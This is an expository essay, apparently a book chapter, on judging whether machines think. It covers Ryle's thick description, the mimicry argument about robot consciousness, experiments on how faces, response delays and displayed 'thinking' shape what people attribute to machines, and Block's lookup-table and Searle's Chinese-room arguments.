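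Many philosophers have read Gilbert Ryle as a behaviourist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*. In a 1968 lecture, he gave an example of how little we can learn from a movement alone. Two boys each quickly close their right eye, one because of an involuntary twitch and the other to wink at an accomplice. A third boy might make the same movement to mock the winker, or to practise mocking him. A "thin" description covers only the movement of the eyelid, while a "thick" description includes what the boy is up to. On Ryle's view, the winker closes his eye for a purpose, in a setting where the accomplice can understand the signal, and does not perform a second, hidden act.

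The lecture's title is a question about what *Le Penseur* (*The Thinker*), Rodin's statue of a seated man with his chin on his hand, is doing. According to the London Review of Books' *Ryle Remembered*, Ryle felt that he had not solved the problem of silent reflection in his best-known book, *The Concept of Mind*. Silent reflection is also a problem for anyone who relies on displays. A wink usually has a witness and a result, but someone deep in thought may sit still for an hour, and a model who was only posing for the sculptor could look exactly the same. The statue also looks thoughtful, though it does not think. To tell the thinker from the model, an observer would need to know what each was trying to do, or see what each could do afterwards.

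Ryle also distinguishes thinking from mere reaction. In a passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, he compares thinking to fencing and skating, because it has tasks at which it may succeed or fail and people can do it well or badly. The load face merely reacts to the processor. With the difficulty face, the computer's estimate can be wrong, and a wrong estimate will make the computer abandon a good method or persist with a bad one. A thermostat with a faulty sensor also makes mistakes of a sort, so the possibility of error is not enough for thought, though it does give an onlooker something to test.

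### The best case for the face

A defender of the cartoon face can point out that people see thought in one another's faces without inspecting anyone's brain. One frown proves little, but suppose the brow furrows when a problem becomes hard, furrows more deeply as attempts fail, and relaxes when the solution arrives. If this happens over many problems and goes with sensible changes of method, the frown is part of a pattern of intelligent behaviour. If such a pattern is enough for us to say that a colleague is thinking, the defender can ask why it is not enough for a computer.

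The shop mannequin in Hofstadter's dialogue shows that a human appearance is not enough, but it does not refute this argument. The defender relies on the pattern, which the mannequin lacks because its expression never changes.

A more serious difficulty is that onlookers may supply the pattern themselves. In *Faces and Situational Agency*, Crippen and Rolla (2022) describe how the same face can look different in different settings. A basketball player celebrating a slam dunk seems to be in pain if a photograph leaves out the game. In film, an actor's blank face seems to show different emotions depending on the shots around it (the Kuleshov effect). Crippen and Rolla argue that viewers are not merely projecting in such cases, because the setting provides real information about the emotion.

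That seems right for the basketball player, whose joy and expression both came from the dunk. It is less convincing for the actor. The film uses the same shot of his face each time, so his face cannot be responding to the different scenes, and the editor created the apparent connection. An onlooker who knows that a problem is hard could likewise mistakenly see a connection when the timer face happens to frown during it, but the face counts as evidence only if it changes because the problem changes.

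If the face furrows its brow when the computer has difficulty with a problem, the onlooker has good reason to believe that something in the computer tracks difficulty. But most of what makes this pattern intelligent is the computer's work on the problem. If someone covered the screen, the computer would still change its methods and produce solutions. If the computer stopped working on the problem and only the frown remained, it would be like an actor frowning at an equation he cannot read. The face can help people follow the work, but it adds little to the evidence of intelligence that the work already provides.

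The comparison with a colleague also leaves out how each frown came about. The colleague's frown comes from the shared biological history that mattered to Pat in Hofstadter's dialogue, while somebody drew the cartoon's frown to look like a person's.

### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, turn this kind of difference into an argument about consciousness. They ask what people should assume about behaviourally sophisticated aliens and robots, meaning ones capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation.

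Schwitzgebel and Pober recommend assuming that aliens are conscious unless there is a specific reason for doubt. They suppose that sophisticated behaviour has evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe. If humans were among the very few conscious cases, we would be inexplicably lucky, much as if we lived at the exact centre of the universe. Astronomers avoid assuming that we occupy a special place, and Schwitzgebel and Pober apply the same principle to consciousness.

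Schwitzgebel and Pober do not extend this assumption to what they call consciousness mimics, which are systems that designers have made to resemble conscious beings in order to produce a reaction in an audience. If an alien steps out of a spaceship and greets someone, its greeting is a reason to think that it is conscious. If a social robot gives the same greeting, the greeting alone does not support that conclusion, because its makers wanted it to seem friendly. They think the right starting point is scepticism or uncertainty about whether the robot is conscious, but they do not claim that it isn't.

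Insects provide a comparison. A wasp's yellow and black stripes are a good sign that it can sting. Many harmless hoverflies have similar stripes because predators tend to avoid striped insects. Once we know that an insect is a hoverfly, its stripes are no evidence that it can sting.

In *New in Draft* (2024), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, Schwitzgebel includes current language models such as ChatGPT and Claude among the mimics. But Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say that the argument does not apply to AI whose design has nothing to do with mimicry. They also say that mimics that began to evolve independently of the species they copied would be an intermediate case.

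A machine might think without being conscious, so the argument does not directly answer the question about thinking, but its point about evidence still applies to the cartoon face. If designers would add the frown whether or not the computer thinks, the frown is equally likely in both cases and the likelihood ratio is 1. A designer could add a frown to an unthinking computer in an afternoon. Other signs of thought, such as the ability to solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems, would be harder to add.

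The cartoon face both mimics people and conveys useful information. Somebody copied the drawing from human faces, so its resemblance to a thinking person is no evidence that the computer thinks. But if engineers included the difficulty estimate to help the computer solve problems, the estimate has a use beyond the display. An onlooker can learn the estimate from the frown, just as they could from a warning light.

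Kismet is harder to classify. Breazeal modelled its emotional responses on those of animals, partly to make them seem plausible to people, and she wanted them to encourage people to treat the robot as a socially aware creature. So its inner states, like its face, are partly mimicry. But these states also guide its search for people and toys and make it turn away from things that come too close.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) defends the opposite position, that a machine whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's deserves the same treatment. Such a machine would respond fluidly, express emotion and get the timing right, so anyone who treated it differently would have to rely on something outside the interaction, which the paper takes to be a metaphysical commitment. It adds that if we suspend judgement about the machine's consciousness, consistency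 requires us to suspend judgement about other people's, since we cannot observe theirs directly either.

This is close to Turing's reply to Jefferson, and it has force against anyone who rejects machines simply because they are machines. But evidence from outside the interaction can be ordinary fact rather than metaphysics. A shopkeeper who learns that a perfect-looking banknote came from a forger has a reason to refuse it, and can still accept everyone else's money. Similarly, knowing that somebody designed a robot's smile to please customers is a reason to doubt that smile, but not a neighbour's.

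*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), which predates Schwitzgebel and Pober's paper, raises a possibility that is harder to dismiss. Researchers might discover that an AI agent's mimicry depends on mechanisms that do the same job as the brain mechanisms behind human behaviour. A machine built to imitate people could then have acquired the capacities behind the behaviour it imitates. Schwitzgebel and Pober leave room for this, because they say only that the inference from a mimic's behaviour needs further support, though they find all current attempts to provide it dubious. The possibility is most plausible for behaviour that is hard to imitate, such as long conversation on any subject, and much less plausible for a furrowed brow, which a timer can imitate.

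## Experiments on how faces change what people attribute to machines

A timer can make a cartoon face frown, but this matters mainly if the frown affects what people attribute to the machine. Researchers can test this by changing only the machine's display and keeping its underlying process the same. If people then judge the machine differently, the display must be the cause. Such experiments measure anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human states to things that are not human.

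### Triangles that chase and hide

People can see intentions in things that have no face. *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) describes a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The psychologists Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard cutouts slightly between exposures.

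Thirty-four undergraduates watched the film twice and wrote down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, often about two men fighting over a woman. The other student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms but at one point called the large triangle "he".

Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 students, to interpret the shapes as people. The students largely agreed about the characters. Thirty-five used a word such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 33 said the disc went into the house because it was frightened or wanted protection. A third group, of 44, watched the film backwards. All but two described human actions, but their stories varied much more. The second and third groups had to say what "kind of a person" each shape was, so the first group gives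 the best evidence of what people do without prompting.

None of this shows that the students believed the cardboard had intentions. Heider and Simmel wrote that the large triangle "chases" the other shapes because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated, and the students may have used such words for the same reason. The students were also partly right to see intentions behind the movements, but the intentions were Heider and Simmel's. Many later researchers have used the same film, as *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out, so much of the evidence comes from one set of movements.

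### One robot with three screens

In *Robots with Display Screens*, Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013) tested a wheeled robot that helps people take their blood pressure. Thirty university students and staff each met it three times. Each time, it came into the room, explained how to put on the cuff, read out the result and left. Its screen showed a realistic human face with moving lips, the same face with silver skin and blank holes for eyes, or only the words "healthcare robot". The order varied from person to person.

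After each meeting, the participants filled in a questionnaire that divides mind into agency and experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes agency as the capacity to plan and act, and experience as the capacity to sense and feel. In the blood pressure study, the agency questions covered thinking, recognising emotions and communicating, and the experience questions covered pleasure, pain and consciousness.

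Both scores were highest with the human face and lowest with no face. Each person's ratings varied over the three meetings, and the reported test statistics imply that the screen accounts for about 24% of this variation for agency and 28% for experience. Psychologists would usually call these large effects. The human and silver faces did not differ reliably on either score, so the clearest effect came from having a face at all. The other average ratings were:

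| Rating | No face | Silver face | Human face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike (0–100) | 21.7 | 39.2 | 49.4 |
| Alive (0–100) | 20.5 | 31.3 | 40.6 |
| Sociable (0–6) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Amiable (0–4) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Trustworthy (0–3) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The human face doubled the robot's rating for seeming alive, but only to 41 out of 100. The trustworthiness rating hardly changed, and one participant found the faceless robot "in some ways more honest".

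The participants saw all three screens and knew the researchers were studying which robot people preferred, so they may have looked for differences to report. Part of the rise in perceived agency may also be accurate, because moving lips could help a robot communicate, but a picture on a screen doesn't give a robot any new capacity for thought or pain.

Broadbent and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Gray and Wegner. People watched a video of a robot's head, filmed either from the front, where it looked fairly human, or from the back, where it looked mechanical. Those who saw the front attributed more experience to the robot, but about the same agency. A face may therefore do more to make a machine seem able to feel than to make it seem able to think.

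Newer work gives this some support. In *EmoACT* (2025), people rated a more expressive robot higher for experience than a basic version, but not significantly higher for intelligence or for how human or alive it seemed. The researchers had added software to generate the robot's emotions, so the underlying process also differed somewhat between the two versions. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* reports earlier results that point in a similar direction. One study found that people attributed more experience to humanlike robots than to mechanical ones, and another found that a robot's behaviour affected its perceived agency.

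The style of a robot's face can matter very little. In *Embarrassment in HRI*, ratings of a robot's character averaged 74.7 with a human face and 72.0 with an anime face, a small gap given that individual ratings typically varied by about 20 points. Behaviour made a much bigger difference, with averages of 80.4 for a robot with a neutral personality and 63.8 for one that ridiculed people.

Findings also differ on whether a more human appearance makes a machine eerie. Broadbent's participants found the silver face eerier than the human one, and their eeriness ratings had no clear relation to how human the robot seemed. But *Wait for It* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which a more human appearance made virtual characters seem both more human and eerier.

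What people believe about a robot can also change what they see in its face. In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, participants read a robot's neutral expression as more negative if they had learned something bad about it, such as that it reported children to the secret police, and as more positive if they had learned something good, such as that it taught social skills to people with autism. An observer who already thinks a machine is clever might likewise see concentration in its face and then cite the face as further evidence that it is clever, which would count the same information twice.

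### A robot that scratches its head

*Expressing Thought* (2011) describes the experiment closest to the furrowed brow. To make robots safer, Takayama, Dooley and Ju tried to make their planning visible with techniques from animated films. Robots often stand still while they plan a movement and then start suddenly. Even robotics researchers had mistaken a planning robot for an idle one and narrowly avoided its moving arm.

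Dooley, an animator at Pixar, made short animations of the PR2 robot opening a door, delivering a drink, showing someone into a room and asking for help to plug itself in. In some versions, the robot showed forethought, for example by looking around the door handle and scratching its head. In others, it made only the movements the task required. Some versions also showed it reacting to the result, with happiness if it succeeded and disappointment if it failed. Each of the 273 online participants saw one combination of these features and rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7.

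Forethought made the robot more appealing (4.83, against 4.27 without it) and more approachable (5.05 against 4.54), but did not significantly affect how intelligent or competent it seemed. It also made viewers surer that they knew what the robot was trying to do (5.69 against 5.20), but not reliably better at describing it. This is worrying because a display that increases confidence without improving accuracy can mislead people. The measure of accuracy was crude, though, because it counted a description as correct if it contained one of two keywords, such as "open" or "enter" for the door. Accuracy depended far more on the scene than on forethought, with 84% of descriptions correct for the door and 29% for showing someone into a room.

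Showing a feeling about the result, by contrast, raised the robot's combined score for intelligence and competence about as much as succeeding at the task did. The score rose from 3.86 to 4.72 when the robot reacted to the result, and from 3.86 to 4.74 when it succeeded.

The viewers' judgement may have been more reasonable than this result suggests. A robot that shows disappointment only when it fails seems to have detected the failure, which is a useful ability. The versions without reactions gave viewers no sign of this ability. Takayama and colleagues could have tested this explanation by including a robot that celebrated its failures. If viewers had found that robot just as intelligent, they would have been responding to the show of emotion alone.

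### Pauses and visible "thinking"

Chatbots make it easier to change the display while keeping the process the same, because software can delay an answer without altering the model that writes it. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, had 240 people use GPT-4o for tasks such as inventing a slogan or improving a letter to a friend. Each answer began to appear 2, 9 or 20 seconds after the person's message, depending on their group.

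People who waited 2 seconds for a chatbot's answers rated them as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did, although the model did no extra work during the longer waits. People often took the delay to mean that the AI was deliberating, though long waits frustrated some of them or made them doubt the system's reliability. The delay did not change how they used the chatbot, and the number of messages they sent depended on the kind of task.

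Earlier experiments found much the same effect on how human a chatbot seems. According to *Beyond Words* (2025), people judged chatbots that paused before replying to be more human-like than those that replied almost instantly, even though they knew they were talking to a machine. The thirty-second pause in Turing's specimen dialogue might therefore make the respondent seem more human as well as avoid suspicion.

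Some chatbots display text presented as thinking before they reply. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, asked people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a situation that had upset them. Before the advice appeared, one group saw five seconds of "thinking" about giving emotional support, another saw "thinking" about giving expert guidance, and a third saw none. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice for all three groups.

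People found the chatbot warm and empathic when its "thinking" was about emotional support, and competent and trustworthy when it was about expertise. Without any "thinking", they found it less warm and felt it was making little effort. In the "thinking" text, the chatbot only stated what it aimed to do and showed no reasoning that led to its advice. It seemed more competent largely because it said it would rely on good evidence.

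Visible reasoning does not always have an advantage. Cox and colleagues mention an experiment in which answers came with step-by-step reasoning, references or no explanation. Users were most satisfied with the answers that included references, which give them something to check.

The studies of 2025 and 2026 confirm that displays can change what people attribute to a machine, but not that every display makes a machine seem more intelligent. Expressive faces mainly affected judgements about feeling, while pauses and "thinking" text affected judgements closer to thought, such as how thoughtful an answer seemed.

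### What a change in judgement can show

In the best-controlled of these experiments, the researchers decided which face or delay each person would see, so the display carried no information about how well the machine worked. It still changed people's judgements. This counts against using untrained judgement as a test of thought, because a designer could raise a machine's score by changing its display, without making it any better at thinking.

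The participants in these experiments may have had sensible reasons for their judgments. Some language models take longer when they reason at greater length, and they often give more accurate answers as a result. Someone who has noticed this has good reason to associate a pause with careful work, and Tan and colleagues did not tell participants that the pauses in their experiment had no such connection. Similarly, someone who sees a robot with a sophisticated face might reasonably expect its makers to have spent money on its software too. That reason is weaker for Broadbent's participants, who watched the same robot do the same job with all three screens.

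The results also do not show that displays are never informative. Human faces can mislead people in the same way, but a person who frowns at a page is often having trouble with it, so the frown is still useful evidence.

An experiment that keeps the process fixed cannot reveal a connection like this, because it cannot show whether the display changes when the process does. Researchers would have to vary both. For example, they could give the difficulty face a mixture of easy and hard problems and test whether onlookers could tell them apart from the brow alone. There is some reason to expect displays of this kind to work. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of 27 articles, concludes that animation techniques help people understand a robot's intentions and state. This is more encouraging than Takayama's finding on accuracy, but being able to predict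 what a robot will do next does not establish whether it thinks.

### Does Turing's game control for anthropomorphism?

If even AI researchers readily slip into make-believe about their machines, it is hard to see how anyone can trust a demonstration of machine intelligence. In *Anthropomorphism and AI*, Proudfoot (2011) calls this "the forensic problem of anthropomorphism" and argues that the Turing test solves it.

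Turing had felt tempted to anthropomorphise machines himself. In his 1948 report, he wrote that a chess player facing a paper machine, which is a person following written rules, feels up against "something alive". In *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’* (2022), Proudfoot describes Turing's later imitation game as "anthropomorphism-proofed". The machine is hidden, so its appearance cannot influence the interrogator. Interrogators also have reason to be suspicious, because mistaking a machine for a human would embarrass them. Finally, the interrogator questions a machine and a human in the same way without knowing which is which, so over enough games any tendency to anthropomorphise should affect both players equally.

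The comparison with a human is the most powerful of these safeguards. Suppose an interrogator gives each player a score for seeming human, which consists of what the player's answers deserve plus a bonus that comes from the interrogator's habit of seeing minds everywhere. The difference between the players is then:

(machine's answers + bonus) − (human's answers + bonus) = machine's answers − human's answers

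The bonus cancels out, however large it is. A two-party test has no second score to subtract.

General suspicion would also cancel out, since it lowers both players' scores equally. Embarrassment therefore adds little protection when the interrogator has to choose between two players, unless it leads to harder questions. It matters more when judges assess each player separately, but it is still unreliable. Judges at the 1991 Loebner contest mistook a person for a computer and programs for people.

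The bonus cancels only if it is the same for both players. Hiding the machine removes faces, but it leaves other displays that can give one player a larger bonus. The persona that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate may have worked partly by giving the model a style that interrogators associated with people. The experiments on delays suggest that timing could have a similar effect. Organisers could control for timing by releasing both players' messages at the same fixed intervals, but they could not standardise style without removing much of the conversation that the interrogator is supposed to judge.

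## Two imagined machines: Block's lookup table and Searle's Chinese room

An interrogator who did not anthropomorphise and judged every answer on its merits could still be wrong about what produced the answers. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle each imagined a machine that converses perfectly without thinking. Block's machine looks up every reply in an enormous table. In Searle's, a man who knows no Chinese carries out by hand a program for answering questions in Chinese.

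### A table of every conversation

The idea of the table goes back at least to 1956, when the information theorist Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy remarked that a designer could in principle give a machine a "dictionary" with a response to every possible input. Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* quotes them as saying that this machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but would not fit "our usual intuitive concept" of it. Block turned the idea into a full argument in 1981, and philosophers nicknamed his machine "Blockhead". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often treat the argument as a decisive objection to the Turing test.

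Block first constructs the best behaviourist definition of intelligence he can, so that if it fails, cruder versions fail too. He defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He says "capacity" because a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, may be able to answer sensibly without doing so. The definition leaves out human judges, so nobody can object that judges are gullible. Block even lets the behaviourist assume that someone could explain what makes a reply sensible without mentioning intelligence, although he doubts that this is possible.

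He then imagines a large and clever team of programmers with plenty of time and a very large grant. They work out every conversation two people could type in an hour, provided one of them always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. They store the results as a tree. Its first branches are all the things an interrogator might type first. Each branch leads to a single reply, which then branches into everything the interrogator might type next.

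Suppose the interrogator first asks whether Aunt Bertha likes gardening. The machine finds the branch with exactly those words and types the reply stored there, that she did until her knees got bad. If the interrogator then asks what happened to them, the machine searches only the branches below that reply, finds the matching question, and types that forty years of stairs happened to them. The machine has only moved one step further down the tree, but it seems to have remembered that "them" means her knees because a programmer wrote the second reply with the earlier remarks in mind.

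Block's argument has five steps:

1. According to the definition, anything that has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever an interrogator types is intelligent.
2. The table machine has this capacity in any conversation of up to an hour.
3. The table machine is not intelligent, as anyone who knows how it works can see.
4. The capacity is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, and the definition is false.
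5. Since something else could have the same capacity and be intelligent, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The conclusion is psychologism, and it depends heavily on the third step. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". To show that he is not changing the meaning of "intelligent", he describes Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone who found this out would stop taking the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence, so people already accept that good performance can mislead.

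Block thinks the table machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, and admits that he can't say much about what this richness is. He doesn't think he has to, because one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition. This argument is reasonable for a case as clear as a paper clip, but it gives little guidance about machines that do more than look things up.

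A table made for an hour's conversation would run out after an hour. Block replies that the programmers could make a table for any longer period fixed in advance, and that people have limits too, since nobody could keep talking for five hundred years. A behaviourist might answer that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited time and memory. But to explain why, they would have to describe inner mechanisms that would keep working, which a behaviourist definition cannot refer to.

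Requiring the machine to do more than type would not exclude Block's lookup table. Block argues that an intelligent being could have eyes like film cameras, which can deliver only a finite number of different pictures in a given time. Programmers could in principle list every sequence of pictures and store a movement for each. A robot with such a table would therefore meet Harnad's demand for a machine that can handle objects as well as words.

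### How large the table would be

The table grows extremely fast as the conversation gets longer. Suppose the interrogator can type any of 10,000 different things at each turn, and the conversation lasts 20 turns. The machine needs only one reply to each input, so its replies do not add branches. There are 10,000 branches after one turn and 100 million after two. After 20 turns the number is:

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

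This is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the table would barely fit even if every atom could store a whole reply. A conversation of three turns would need a trillion replies for the last turn alone. One person writing a reply every minute, without a break, would take almost two million years to write them all.

Ten thousand inputs per turn is also far too few. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The computer scientist McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counts inputs of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 commonest words. He estimates that there are about 10³⁶⁷ of these, so that storing the replies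 for a single turn would already be impossible. Fifty turns would give more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ conversations. (McDermott's own total is 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which is lower than his other figures imply, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.)

A table would also need more than the right words to pass. McDermott points out that Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the programmers would have to store a delay with each reply. The judges must not compare notes, because two who typed the same questions would get the same answers. The programmers would also have to deal with recent news. Block suggests they could imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe, who has heard none, or keep updating the table.

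Block accepts that nobody may ever be able to build the machine, but his argument doesn't require it to be built, because he is attacking a definition and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute one. For example, a rhombus with unequal angles would refute the definition of a square as a figure with four equal sides, even if nobody had ever drawn such a rhombus.

Pruss (2024) gives a version of the argument that doesn't need programmers. Suppose there is a fact about how a woman called Alice would answer each possible question after each possible beginning of a conversation. A complete list of her answers is then possible, and so is a machine that replies by reading from it. The machine is possible in principle even if nobody knows what Alice would say, and even though the memory for the list would be larger than the universe.

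### Whose intelligence is in the table?

Someone might object that the table's conversation does depend on intelligence, because the programmers had to think of every reply. On this view, an interrogator who detected a mind would be mistaken only about whose mind it was.

Block agrees that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun for that conversation. He treats this as a reason to reject the definition, which credits the machine with other people's intelligence. He does not think this is true of every program. If people gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents.

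The argument does not depend on the programmers either. Block says that if the same machine had arisen by cosmic accident, it would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would be just as simple. In that case there would be no other mind for the interrogator to detect.

McDermott attacks the third step of Block's argument, and suggests that the table machine might be intelligent after all. He asks readers to suppose that cognitive scientists could write a program that thinks as Aunt Bertha does, apart perhaps from having conscious feelings. (Someone who thinks no program could do this has no need of the table to show that conversation is not enough.) The program reads a remark, works out a reply, updates its beliefs and waits for the next remark. McDermott then describes how software could turn it into a table:

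1. The software lists every remark that the interrogator might type and makes a separate branch of the program for each.
2. The remark is now fixed within each branch, so the software does all the calculations that depend on it in advance. It keeps the finished reply and the updated beliefs.
3. It repeats these steps for the next remark, and continues until the branches cover the whole hour.
4. There is now nothing left to calculate, so the program no longer needs its beliefs. All that remains is a reply for every possible sequence of remarks, which is Block's table.

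Programmers already speed up programs with software that makes much smaller changes of this kind. None of the changes affects what Aunt Bertha's program would type, and McDermott sees no plausible point in the series at which the program could stop being intelligent.

This argument has two weaknesses. Small changes can add up to a large one without a clear point where it happens, as when a man gradually goes bald. More seriously, the second step involves running the Aunt Bertha program on every possible conversation. If the program thinks, it does its thinking then, and the table only records the results. McDermott himself refuses to count a table made by actors improvising every conversation, because the interrogator would really be talking to the actors after a delay. The same objection seems to apply when a thinking program replaces the actors.

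McDermott also argues, more persuasively, that a tree can describe a machine without being stored inside it. Any computer that converses predictably for an hour would give a fixed reply to each possible sequence of remarks, so one could in principle draw a tree of its replies, however it produced them. Pruss's list describes Alice in the same way. The existence of such a tree therefore does not show that a machine is unintelligent. Block's objection applies only if the machine stores the tree and looks up its replies in it.

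### What a pass can still show

Adding a condition that excludes the table could save the definition. Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids this explosive growth. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns what goes on inside the machine. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber accepts that Block has refuted the original definition, but argues that a conversation can provide evidence about whether a machine meets the added condition.

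The first part of his argument is about sampling. Suppose an interrogator picks a number of conversations at random, *k*, and the machine replies sensibly in at least 75% of them. A machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations might do this well by luck, but the probability is less than:

e^(−*k*/16)

For 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. A good enough record in a sample is therefore extremely strong evidence that the machine can handle a large share of the conversations it has not had.

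The second part is about storage, because a machine that relies on a table must also store replies for all those other conversations. Shieber generously puts the storage capacity of the universe at 10²⁰⁰ bits. Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people can speak in less than a minute, there are more texts than the universe has bits. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as he supposes, about 800 words would be enough. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he sets a still lower limit, saying that a memorising machine could pass a test of only a few seconds.

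Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so the whole table could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that, according to a principle of modern physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter is divided.

Real interrogators, however, do not choose conversations at random. Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk, so a table of common small talk might go undetected for longer than Shieber's figures suggest. But an interrogator who suspected a table could soon ask something unusual for which it had no stored reply.

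Block's machine can refute a definition of thinking, but because of these limits it doesn't weaken a pass as evidence of thinking. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability that an unthinking machine passes. One would calculate it by multiplying each kind of unthinking machine's chance of passing by the probability that an unthinking machine is of that kind, then adding the results. A complete table would pass every time, but no actual unthinking machine could contain one, so it adds nothing to the total and leaves the ratio unchanged.

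Passing the test may still be weak evidence of thought, because other unthinking machines might pass too. Shieber says he has answered only Block's argument. Block suggests that a machine with a relatively small set of trees and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who often get bored, misread questions or ramble.

McDermott doubts this. In his example, a judge types "My name is Pradeep" and tells the machine to remember it. A full table would need a separate set of branches for every possible name. A programmer could save space by having the machine store the name and insert it later, but the table is so large that this would hardly shrink it. To shrink it enough, programmers would have to find general ways to represent facts, follow a topic and work out what a sentence means. As they did so, it would become less and less obvious that the machine was unintelligent. A language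 model has far too few adjustable numbers to store Block's table, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way, which may or may not amount to thinking.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is meant to cover every program, however economical. He was responding to what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. One of his examples was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burnt one, and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program can answer that he did not, although the story does not say so.

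Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to send out when certain others come in, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions about the story, the symbols he sends out answers, and the rules a program. The rules are so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that if following the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make a computer understand it either.

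Searle later set out the reasoning more formally. In his argument, syntax means the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics means what the symbols are about.

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Minds have semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

Searle intends the room to support the third premise, since the man follows the syntax without understanding the meaning. Critics can accept the first two premises but deny that this example establishes the third. They can also point out that a running program, unlike rules on paper, is a physical process in which states cause other states. Functionalists think this kind of causal organisation could be enough for understanding.

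### The system, the robot and other minds

The best-known objection is the systems reply. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the symbols and his notes. The whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system but still would not understand Chinese.

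This answer assumes that the man would know about any understanding that took place inside him. Supporters of the systems reply can deny this and say that memorising the rules would create a second mind, which used the man's brain but had its own beliefs. It would say in Chinese that it understood the story, while the man would say in English that he did not. Searle finds it absurd that a few rules and scraps of paper could make such a difference, but this picture is misleading. If the program took 100 billion steps to produce each word, and the man did one step a second, he would need about 3,000 years to write a word. Searle can fairly reply that size and speed do not turn syntax into meaning, but few people have reliable intuitions about a process that large.

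McDermott says that Searle identifies one part of a computer with a person, and then attributes to the computer the mental states that person would have. A computer does not contain a little man who reads instructions, so nothing follows from what such a man would understand.

According to Block, the philosopher William Lycan made a similar point about one of Block's earlier thought experiments. Someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing inside a person's brain would see other molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Block thinks this problem disappears if a single person does all the work, because no crowd of workers distracts attention from the whole. Searle's room has only one worker, but watching that worker follow one rule at a time might still be as uninformative as watching a molecule.

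Intuitions also seem to depend on whether the observer is inside or outside the room. Shieber imagines passing notes in Italian to a room that gives sometimes clever and always insightful answers for an hour. He thinks people outside would find it silly to say that the room was only faking intelligence. Searle asks readers to imagine themselves inside, where they see the rules but can't follow the conversation. Neither position gives a clear view of the whole system, so neither intuition should carry much weight without further argument.

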